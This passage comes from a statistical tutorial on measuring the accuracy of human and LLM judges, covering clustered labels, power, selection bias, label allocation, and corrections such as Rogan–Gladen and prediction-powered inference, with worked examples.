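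Measures such as F1 and Cohen's kappa aren't simple averages, so Wilson's formula doesn't apply to them. For F1, Bowyer and colleagues estimated a joint distribution for the shares of true and false positives and negatives, drew 2,000 sets of shares from it, and computed F1 for each set. The same procedure would work for kappa. An earlier section covered intervals for correlations.

### Labels that are not independent

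All these formulas assume that each label is a separate piece of evidence. If five of the pairs are responses to the same prompt, R may get all five wrong for the same reason. Suppose that each prompt supplies m pairs and that the rater's results on two pairs from the same prompt have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent pairs, so n labels are worth

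effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 100 pairs came from 20 prompts with five pairs each, and ρ were 0.25, the 100 labels would be as informative as 50 independent labels. R's interval would widen from 69–85% to 65–87%.

Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for this correlation, on three tests of language models. The last column below converts the ratios into effective sample sizes.

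| Test | Questions | What related questions share | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Worth about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | A passage of text | 3.05 | 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | A passage of text | 1.10 | 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | A problem, in several languages | 1.88 | 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides far less information. Readers can't tell this from the number of questions alone, so Miller suggests also reporting the number of clusters.

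*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles clusters by resampling whole questions. It cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true value only 57% to 76% of the time.

Clustered standard errors need many clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, they produced intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own accuracy had the right coverage, but the simulated data came from that same model. If there are only five prompts, the best remedy is to find more.

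Labels from the same rater also form a cluster. If five crowd workers label 20 pairs each, a correlation of only 0.05 between results from the same worker reduces the effective sample size from 100 labels to 51, because each cluster is large. In simulations for *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), tracking the same raters across items produced higher p-values than ignoring who gave each label. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one data set and from 9 to 20 on another. H is a single person, so the 100 pairs can support an estimate of H's own accuracy, but they include only one rater if used to estimate the accuracy of crowd workers in general.

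### How many pairs a comparison needs

As with correlations, the overlap between R's and H's intervals is a poor test of whether they differ in accuracy, because both raters judged the same pairs. Analysing the difference on each pair is better. A pair scores +1 if only R matches the expert (16 pairs), −1 if only H does (10 pairs), and 0 otherwise. The scores average 0.06 and their variance is 0.26 − 0.06² = 0.256, so the standard error of the average is 5.1 points. Treating the raters as two separate samples would give 6.1.

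The 95% interval for R's lead runs from −4 to +16 points. If the two raters were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would have a probability of 0.33 (exact McNemar test). The data are therefore compatible with both a large lead for R and a small lead for H.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. Let δ be the true lead and d the share of pairs on which exactly one rater is right. For a significant result, the observed lead must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of samples, the true lead must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Solving for the number of pairs gives

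n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

With d = 0.26 and δ = 0.06, n is about 565. (Miller's version uses the same variance in both terms and gives 559.) With the 100 pairs at hand, the power to detect a six-point lead is about 22%.

| True lead | Share of pairs on which exactly one rater is right | Pairs needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 26% | 202 |
| 6 points | 26% | 565 |
| 3 points | 26% | 2,265 |
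| 6 points | 10% | 216 |

Detecting a difference in accuracy half as large between two raters takes roughly four times as many labeled pairs. For a difference of a given size, fewer pairs are enough when the raters usually make the same choices, because the measured difference is less noisy.

The six-point lead in this calculation comes from the same noisy sample, so the true lead might be three points or zero. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, advise against computing an experiment's power from its own result, because doing so only restates the p-value. An evaluator can instead set δ in advance to the smallest lead that would change the decision.

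To compare R and H, the expert only has to judge the pairs on which they disagree, which are 26% of the 565 pairs, or about 147. When R and H pick the same response, they are both right or both wrong, so the expert's choice can't affect the difference between their accuracies. An evaluator who also wants to know how accurate R is will need labels for a random sample of the other pairs.

### Why significant results from small samples exaggerate

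Suppose R's true lead over H is six points, and an evaluator tests both on 100 pairs. On 26 of those pairs, exactly one rater is right. The exact McNemar test is significant at the 5% level only if those 26 split 19 to 7 or more unevenly, a lead of at least 12 points. Every significant result in R's favour would therefore show at least double the true lead. An evaluator who reports only significant results will exaggerate the lead even if every label is correct.

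Card and colleagues simulated a similar comparison. The better model was right where the other was wrong on 6% of items, and the reverse happened on 4%, so its true lead was two points. With 500 items, McNemar's test had a power of about 25%, and the significant results exaggerated the lead by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80% and the average exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1. At very low power, some significant results even show the worse model ahead.

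Card and colleagues also reviewed human evaluations from a 2019 conference on language processing. Of 117 comparisons between a new system and its best competitor, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item. With the variability they found in most of their reference data sets, a study with 100 items and three workers had too little power to detect a true difference smaller than a fifth of the rating scale.

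### The best of many judges

Trying many judges or prompts on one small set causes the same kind of exaggeration. Suppose a developer tests 20 judge prompts on the same 100 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 75%. Each score has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 83% on average, although it is no better than the others.

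Prompts usually differ in true accuracy, so choosing the one with the highest score helps, but the true gain is smaller than the measured gain. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 75% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Over many repetitions of this experiment, the averages would be roughly as follows.

| | All 20 prompts | The prompt with the highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on the 100 items used to choose | 75% | 85% |
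| True accuracy | 75% | 78% |
| Score on 100 fresh items | 75% | 78% |

The winner appears ten points better than average but is really about three points better. The exaggeration is smaller if the prompts tend to fail on the same items, because those failures lower every score equally.

Scoring the chosen prompt on a fresh test set removes the bias. A developer with only 100 labels can choose on 50 and test on the other 50. Choosing on fewer items is less reliable, but in this example it lowers the chosen prompt's true accuracy by less than a point. The larger problem is that the final estimate has a standard error of about 6 points. If the developer also dislikes the result, changes the prompt and tests again on the same 50 items, those items become part of the selection and are no longer a fresh test set.

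A developer who wants to say which judges differ can correct the p-values instead. Twenty judges can be paired in 190 ways, and if all were equally good, about nine of the 190 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the procedure to every comparison the user ran, including those the user might not have reported. The correction limits false claims of a difference, but the winner's score is still too high.

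### More items or more labels per item?

A fixed budget of labels can cover many items once or fewer items several times. Suppose a rater judges N items K times each. Write B for the variance between items (how much the rater's chance of being right varies from item to item) and W for the average variance within an item. Then

variance of the average = B/N + W/(N × K)

If the total number of labels is T = N × K, this variance equals (B × K + W)/T. For a fixed T, it rises with K, so one label per item is best for estimating an average. When H judged the 100 pairs twice, the estimates were B = 0.10 and W = 0.10. The table shows the standard error of H's accuracy with 200 judgments.

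| Use of 200 judgments by H | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| 200 pairs, once each | 3.2 points |
| 100 pairs, twice each | 3.9 points |
| 40 pairs, five times each | 5.5 points |

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings. Rating n documents once each produced consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice each.

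This comparison counts only H's labels, but each new pair also needs an expert's. If an expert label costs c times as much as one of H's, the best number of H's judgments per pair is √(c × W/B). With c = 20 and W = B, this is √20, or between four and five.

Repeated runs of LLM judges and the models they grade are often cheap, but they can't reduce the variance between items. In an example by Miller, question difficulty varies uniformly from 0 to 1, which makes the within-item variance W twice the between-item variance B. Answering each question twice cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

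Repeated judge calls become more useful when the supply of items runs out. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) treats a benchmark as a fixed set of N₀ items, which multiplies the between-item term by (1 − N/N₀). Once the judge has scored every item, that term is zero, and only repeated calls can make the benchmark average more precise. The term still applies if the evaluator wants to generalise to new items.

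*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested how to allocate model calls on a multiple-choice benchmark with 200 available questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the paper's method used all the questions before varying the prompt wording. A strategy that used only one wording stopped improving once it had used all the questions, and with larger call budgets its error was twice that of the paper's method.

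### When several labels per item are worth the cost

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Forest vs Tree* that adding raters per item is often more effective than adding items, which seems to contradict the case for more items. They fitted simulated responses to real data sets on topics such as toxicity and offensiveness. In the simulation, model A answered from the same distribution as the human raters and model B from a distorted version, so A was always better. They then varied the number of items and raters to find which combinations detected the difference.

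Their results for accuracy favour more items over more labels per item. In one simulation of toxicity ratings with 2,500 labels, A scored higher than B 86% of the time with one label per item, 70% with five and 56% with 25. The exceptions included a question with 12 answer categories, where 100 labels per item worked best. Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), write in a later summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, that more items usually help most for matching the majority vote, and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

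The two aims differ because estimates of the range of opinion are biased when each item has few labels. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model correctly predicts 60%. With one label, the observed share is either 0% or 100%, so the model appears to be off by 48 points on average. With ten labels the apparent error is 12 points, and with 100 it is 4. Adding more comments would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. For total variation, which measures this kind of gap between two distributions, Pandita and colleagues generally found the clearest results with 40 or more raters per item. On every data set, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to detect the difference with at least one metric.

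Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, similarly found that five to ten numerical ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. Both papers depend on simulated responses, and Pandita and colleagues lacked the budget to check their results on newly collected data.

Evaluators also need repeated labels on the same items to estimate a rater's precision, and can use them to make the reference labels more accurate. In the earlier example, the expert was right on 90% of pairs, so R's true accuracy of 85% was measured as 78%. Labelling more pairs would not correct this error. If three such experts err independently of one another and of R, their majority label is right 97.2% of the time, and R's measured accuracy rises to 83%. The third expert is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens on 18% of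 pairs, so this takes an average of 2.18 labels per pair.

### Stratified and sequential labelling

An evaluator who can predict where a rater will make more errors needs fewer labels for the same precision. Suppose R's two scores are far apart in half of a large pool of pairs, where R is 95% accurate, and close together in the other half, where it is 61% accurate. Sampling the same number of pairs from each half prevents either half from being over-represented by chance. This lowers the variance of the accuracy estimate by 17%, so 100 labels give about the same precision as 120 labels from a simple random sample.

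The gain is larger if the evaluator labels more pairs where the results vary more. The best allocation is proportional to each stratum's size times its standard deviation, which here means 31 labels for the easy half and 69 for the hard half. The 100 labels are then worth about 138 random ones. (Choosing by the correct label is a different problem, which the next section covers.)

The estimate must weight each half by its share of the pool. Without weights, R's accuracy would come out at about 72% instead of 78%, because the sample contains a larger share of hard pairs than the pool does. Small strata also bring back zero-width intervals. R would make no errors on the 31 easy pairs about 20% of the time, and the usual formula would then give its accuracy there a standard error of zero. Stratifying gains almost nothing when accuracy is similar across strata, as it would be if the pairs were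 divided by whether R picks the longer response, since R is right on 77% of the pairs where it does and 80% of the others.

Evaluators can also adjust the allocation as results arrive. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives more calls to responses whose scores vary more from run to run, estimating those variances as it goes. The method is designed to minimise the largest error on any single response, so its allocation may not be the best for estimating an overall average. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between new tasks and repeated runs, and uses disagreements between runs to bound the error. With 1,100 outputs for each model configuration on a coding benchmark, its intervals were narrower than those from random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 30.6%. Random sampling would need about twice as many outputs to match that. The gain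 depends on repeated runs mostly giving the same result.

Sequential labelling means stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Checking an ordinary p-value after each batch raises the risk of a false positive. If two raters are equally accurate and an evaluator tests five times, at equal intervals during labelling, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14% rather than 5%. Card and colleagues warn that with no limit on the number of labels, an evaluator can always reach significance eventually. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each of the five tests keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. Stopping early on a significant result still tends to exaggerate the leading rater's advantage, because a lucky run of labels triggers the stop.

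A different kind of stopping rule uses no p-values and only determines which rater agrees with the expert more often on a fixed set of items. R and H disagree on 26 of the 100 pairs, so the expert can stop after agreeing with one rater on 14 of them. If the expert labels the pairs in random order, this would take about 22 labels on average, only four fewer than labeling all 26.

Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, developed an exact rule of this kind for classifiers that can decline to answer when unsure. His score depends on how classifiers rank their own confidence, so even items on which they all give the same answer may need labels. In ten tests with image classifiers, his method needed 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels to identify the winner with certainty. That certainty applies only to the set of items tested, and a close result could reverse on another sample.

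## Correcting an automatic judge's scores with a few human labels

Several statistical methods use a calibration set (a small set of items that both an automatic judge and an expert have labelled) to correct the judge's verdicts on a much larger set.

Suppose a developer's new model always writes a longer response than its rival. The developer wants to know the new model's true win rate, the share of pairs in which the expert would prefer its response. The reward model R scores the new model's response higher in 70% of 1,000 fresh pairs. The calibration set is the 100 labelled pairs of the running example, and we assume for now that they come from the same population as the fresh pairs. The expert preferred the longer response in 60 of the 100 calibration pairs.

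### Why the raw rate is biased

R favours the new model in most of the pairs it deserves to win, and in some that it deserves to lose. If θ is the true win rate, then

expected raw rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

R's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 60%, so its expected raw win rate is 0.4 + 0.5θ, where θ is the true win rate. The expected raw rate therefore ranges from 40% for a model that should win no pairs to 90% for a model that should win them all. R's length bias raises a true win rate of 60% to a raw rate of 70%. The usual interval around that 70% runs from 67% to 73%, which excludes the true rate, and judging more pairs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

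The 0.5 in front of θ is Youden's J. When the true win rate rises by one point, the raw rate rises by J points, so the gap between two such models in R's raw rates is only half the true gap. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for choosing between judges because it doesn't depend on the mix of items. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

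R's raw rate is too high for models whose true win rate is below 80% and too low for those above it. Subtracting 10 points from every model's score would therefore be right for only some models.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) point out in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge that agrees with the reference on 90% of items can still be biased by up to 10 points in either direction, depending on whether its errors cancel. Of R's 22 errors, 16 favour the longer response and 6 favour the shorter one, which leaves a bias of 10 points.

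Dorner and colleagues also show that a weak judge can reverse the ranking of stronger models. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 of the other 20, so its true accuracy is 85%. The judge gives it 95%, because the two agree on those 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the other 20, but the judge scores it at 85% when its true accuracy is 95%.

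### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If we know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, we can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / J

For the new model this gives (0.70 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50 = 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

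All three inputs have sampling error. If the raw rate is too high by a small amount e, the estimate is too high by e/J. If the specificity is too high by e, the estimate is too high by (1 − θ)e/J, and if the sensitivity is too high by e, the estimate is too low by θe/J. These errors are independent of one another, so their variances add:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

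Here p is the raw rate on n fresh items, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ items whose correct label is "yes" and m₀ whose correct label is "no". In the example, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00021, 0.00054 (from the 60 "yes" pairs) and 0.00096 (from the 40 "no" pairs). Their sum, 0.00171, divided by 0.25 is 0.00684. The standard error is 8.3 points, and the 95% interval is 60% plus or minus 16 points. Running R on a million pairs would only reduce the margin to 15 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

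The expert's 100 labels alone give an estimate of 60% plus or minus 9.6 points, which is more precise than the estimate from correcting R's verdicts this way.

Lee and colleagues use a version of this interval designed for small samples. They add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong one to each half of the calibration set, so a judge with no observed errors doesn't get a variance of zero. For the new model, the interval runs from 43% to 77%. In simulations with 1,000 test items, 200 calibration items and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw rate almost never did, except near the few true values where the judge's errors canceled out.

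For the same judge, they report that about 200 calibration items are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide when the raw pass rate is 30% and the test set is very large. This case is unusually favourable because the corrected score is (0.3 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0, and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. At a raw rate of 50%, an interval 10 points wide would require almost 900 calibration items according to the variance formula, but about 340 human labels without a judge.

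With few labels, the corrected rate can be less accurate than the raw rate, as Matthias Greiner pointed out for disease surveys in 2003. If the developer had only 50 labelled pairs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would typically be off by 11 points, compared with 10 for R's raw rate and 7 for the 50 expert labels alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's average error and subtracts it:

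estimate = raw rate on fresh items − (judge's rate − expert's rate, both on the calibration set)

R favours the longer response in 70 of the labelled pairs and the expert does in 60, so the estimate is 70 − 10 = 60%. To find the variance of this estimate, we score each labelled pair +1 if R wrongly favours the longer response, −1 if it wrongly favours the shorter, and 0 if it is right. These scores have a variance of 0.22 − 0.10² = 0.21. The estimate's variance is 0.21/1,000 + 0.21/100 = 0.00231, which gives plus or minus 9.4 points.

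PPI is slightly more precise than the expert labels alone here, but with a worse judge it can be less precise. If the crowd rater H judged the 1,000 pairs instead of R, PPI would give plus or minus 10.8 points. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = expert's rate + λ × (judge's rate on fresh items − judge's rate on calibration items)

The term in brackets shows whether the calibration set contains too many or too few items that the judge scores highly, and λ sets how far to adjust the expert's rate for this. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI.

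The labelled pairs show how large the adjustment should be. When R picks the longer response, the expert also prefers it in 54 of 70 pairs (77%). When R picks the shorter, the expert prefers the longer in 6 of 30 (20%). Replacing a pair where R picks the shorter response with one where it picks the longer therefore raises the number of pairs in which the expert prefers the longer by 0.77 − 0.20 = 0.57 on average. This is the best λ if R judges an unlimited number of fresh pairs. With 1,000 fresh pairs and 100 labelled ones, R's rate on the fresh pairs is slightly uncertain, and the best λ is 0.57/(1 + 100/1,000) = 0.52.

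In general, the best λ is the covariance of the judge's and the expert's choices, divided by the variance of the judge's choices and by 1 + m/n, for m labelled and n fresh items. The variance of the estimate is then

variance = (expert's variance / m) × (1 − ρ² / (1 + m/n))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the expert's choices. For R, ρ² is 0.286 and the expert's variance is 0.24, so the variance is 0.00178 and the interval is 60% plus or minus 8.3 points. The developer would need about 135 expert labels to match this without R. With H as the judge, PPI++ gives plus or minus 8.7 points, so even H's verdicts help a little. These calculations treat λ as fixed. Estimating it from the same few labels makes the estimate slightly biased and the interval a little too narrow.

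### Why Rogan–Gladen is less precise

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimate can be written in the same form as PPI++, with λ equal to 1/J. For R, this makes λ equal to 2, almost four times the best value.

Suppose R had preferred the new model in 74% of the fresh pairs instead of 70%. R's rate on 100 pairs has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a 4-point gap between the two sets could easily be chance. The PPI++ estimate would rise from 60% to 62%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would rise from 60% to 68%, because the method treats the whole gap as a difference in true win rate, and the true win rate has to change by 8 points to move R's rate by 4.

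Rogan–Gladen uses the expert's labels only to estimate R's error rates. The expert preferred the longer response in 60% of a random sample, which is direct evidence about the win rate, but the method doesn't use it.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, provided the samples are large and the labelled items are a random sample of all the items. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest large-sample variance possible for a well-behaved estimator based on the same verdicts and labels.

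In their simulations, 20 to 200 of the 2,000 items had human labels. When the judge was right on 60% of both kinds of item, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, which is only 0.2 for such a judge, so it multiplies every sampling error by five. Averaged over the settings they tried, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals.

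Chen and colleagues then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They compared Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. A random tenth of the votes (41 to 49 per comparison) served as the calibration set.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
| --- | --- |
| PPI++ | 27–30 points |
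| PPI | 35–44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |

A win rate has to lie between 0% and 100%, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals rule out almost nothing. For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the intervals from the raw rates never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. The usual formula gives an interval 24 to 26 points wide from the human votes alone, so these judges, whose estimated J was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing useful even with PPI++.

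Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. A judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of item must be right at least 85% of the time, and at 85% the correction helps only when the true rate is near 50%. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, it helps when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

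Both approaches extend to scores with more than two levels. Rogan–Gladen then requires estimating how often the judge gives each score for each correct score, which is 30 separate rates for a six-point scale. PPI and PPI++ work directly on average scores. If the relationship between the judge's scores and the expert's is curved, Chen and colleagues get narrower intervals by estimating the expert's average separately for each score the judge gives.

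### When the labelled items come from somewhere else

So far we have assumed that the labelled pairs are a random sample of the pairs we want to evaluate. Often they are left over from an earlier project, and the new system is better or worse than the one whose outputs the expert labelled.

Suppose the new model still always writes the longer response, but the expert would prefer its response in only 40% of pairs. If R's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, R's rate on the fresh pairs is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. The table shows each method's results for this model, using the same 100 old labels. The margins in the third column are from the original example.

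| Method | λ | Margin with a random calibration set | Estimate when the true rate is 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert labels alone | 0 | ±9.6 points | 60% |
| PPI++ | 0.52 | ±8.3 points | 55% |
| PPI | 1 | ±9.4 points | 50% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2 | ±16 points | 40% |

Only Rogan–Gladen recovers the new win rate. Correcting for a real difference between the two sets requires the large λ that made it imprecise. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where the true pass rate was 50% and the calibration set's pass rate varied from 25% to 75%. All the other methods they compared were biased unless the two rates matched.

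This also allows an evaluator to choose calibration items by their correct label. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten items of each kind to get rough error rates, then divide the remaining labels so that

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

For R the ratio is 0.43 × 2 = 0.86, which gives about 46 "no" pairs and 54 "yes" pairs instead of 40 and 60. The margin would shrink only from 16.2 to 15.9 points. The formula is an approximation for judges with sensitivity and specificity close to 100%. The gain is larger when a random sample would contain very few items of one kind.

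Nobody knows an item's correct label until the expert has judged it, so this method requires items that are already labelled, or items built to be right or wrong. It also deliberately makes the calibration set unrepresentative, so an evaluator would have to reweight those labels before using them for PPI++.

Rogan–Gladen is robust only if the judge's error rates are the same for old and new items. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could change these rates. If R's specificity fell from 60% to 50% on the new model's pairs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be 8 points too high in the original example. The developer would probably not notice the drop, because a specificity measured on 40 pairs has a margin of error of about 15 points.

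One remedy is to estimate error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correct the score within each group, and combine the results. Lee and colleagues suggest this as an extension. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's true and false positive rates into a different estimator, which also has a version for separate groups. Each group needs its own calibration labels.

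### Reusing one calibration set for two models

Evaluators are most tempted to reuse old labels when they compare models. Suppose they have labels for an existing model and none for its challenger. With Rogan–Gladen they can apply one set of error rates to both. The specificity then cancels from the difference, which leaves

estimated difference = difference in raw rates / J

For a judge with a positive J, this correction can never change which model is ahead. If the wrong model leads on the raw verdicts, the correction increases its apparent lead. PPI++ does not avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can estimate one model's score from another model's labels without bias only if λ is 1/J, which makes it the same as Rogan–Gladen.

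Fiedler demonstrates the problem on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. A judge then read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key provided the reference labels, and a random third of the questions formed the calibration set. These are the biology results with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points.

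| Method | Labels | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 239 | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 478 | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | About 239 | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 478 | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

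Gemma was the better model, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind Qwen. Dividing −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives −33, with an interval far from the true difference. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so Qwen's error rates were badly wrong for Gemma. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer excludes the true difference, but J for Gemma was only 0.09, so the interval covers nearly every possible result.

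PPI++ identified the right winner but overestimated its lead. With the larger calibration set, the PPI++ interval excludes the true difference. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave almost the same PPI++ estimate (+13.3), which suggests that the error came mainly from the labelled questions both judges shared. When J is low, λ is close to zero and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labels.

Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before sharing a calibration set. These checks clearly signalled a problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma's true score there was 0.3 points higher than the other model's, but Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration estimated it to be 8.9 points lower, with an interval for the difference of −15.6 to −3.0.

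The difference in J can also be small when the error rates differ greatly, because J depends only on the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the developer reuses R's error rates for another model, which always writes the shorter response. For that model, R's sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 90%, the reverse of the reused rates, so J is still 0.5. If the model's true win rate is 40%, its raw rate is 30%, and correcting it with the reused rates gives (0.30 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50 = −20%, which is impossible.

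A similar but less extreme case occurred in Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, which was statistically significant, but the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction estimated Gemma's lead at 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have shown that sharing the correction was risky.

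### Which correction to use

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen. Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ or an equivalent method, and Fiedler prefers PPI++ with separate labels for every model. Their mathematics agrees, but their recommendations differ because they make different assumptions about where the labels come from.

Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the items being scored. An evaluator can ensure this by sending the expert a random sample of the new system's outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the labelled items as on the items being scored, which an evaluator cannot ensure. In Fiedler's biology data, this assumption failed between two models answering the same questions.

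PPI++ on a fresh random sample is therefore the better default. It needs new labels for each model, but an evaluator would need new labels anyway to check whether the old error rates still apply, and PPI++ can use those same labels to estimate the score.

Rogan–Gladen is still useful when an expert can't label the new items in time, for example when a developer monitors a system's pass rate every day. The questions and the system change little from day to day, so the judge's error rates are more likely to be stable, and a high J keeps the interval reasonably narrow. Labeling a new batch occasionally would show whether the error rates have changed.

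Whichever method evaluators choose, Fiedler asks them to report whether the scores are corrected, which model's outputs the labels came from, and the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals. If J is low, he advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable estimate.

### The limit on label savings

A judge's verdicts can replace only a limited number of expert labels, however many verdicts there are. When the number of fresh items is very large, the variance of PPI++ is 1 − ρ² times the variance from expert labels alone. The judge therefore multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

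1 / (1 − ρ²)

For R, this limit is 1.4. R's verdicts on 1,000 pairs were worth 35 extra expert labels, and its verdicts on a million pairs would be worth 40. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can exceed this limit using only the expert's labels and the judge's yes-or-no verdicts.

The paper subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data" shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the reference on at least 50% of items, but no more often than the model being tested gets items right. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels. The second condition is likely to hold when an older model judges a newer and better one on questions that are as hard to mark as to answer.

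The next table works out the limit for judges that are equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers.

| Judge's accuracy | Model is right on 50% of items | Model is right on 90% of items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 5.3 times | 2.5 times |

The judge is less useful for the stronger model because it rarely fails. If the model and the judge are both right 90% of the time, the judge marks 18 answers in 100 as wrong, and only half of those are real failures.

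Win rates usually don't meet the condition for the factor-of-two limit, because most are closer to 50% than a judge's agreement rate is. R agrees with the expert on 78% of pairs and the new model wins 60%, so that limit doesn't rule out larger savings. The more general limit still applies, and it is often below two. In Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data, the highest J was GPT-5.2's when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its estimated error rates on that comparison imply a limit of about 1.3.

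Dorner and colleagues also measured the savings on MMLU, an older set of exam questions, and on MT-Bench. The savings rarely exceeded a factor of two, and did so only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Judges have improved since then, but so have the models they judge, and the limit on savings depends on both.

A method that uses more information about each item could do better. For example, R's score gap shows which of its verdicts are less certain, and a prompt's topic may predict where the judge tends to fail. Finer scores alone are unlikely to remove the limit, because Dorner and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker form of the factor-of-two result for judges that give continuous scores. Reducing the number of labels needed by well over a factor of two is most likely where marking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when the judge can compare the answer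 with a worked solution.

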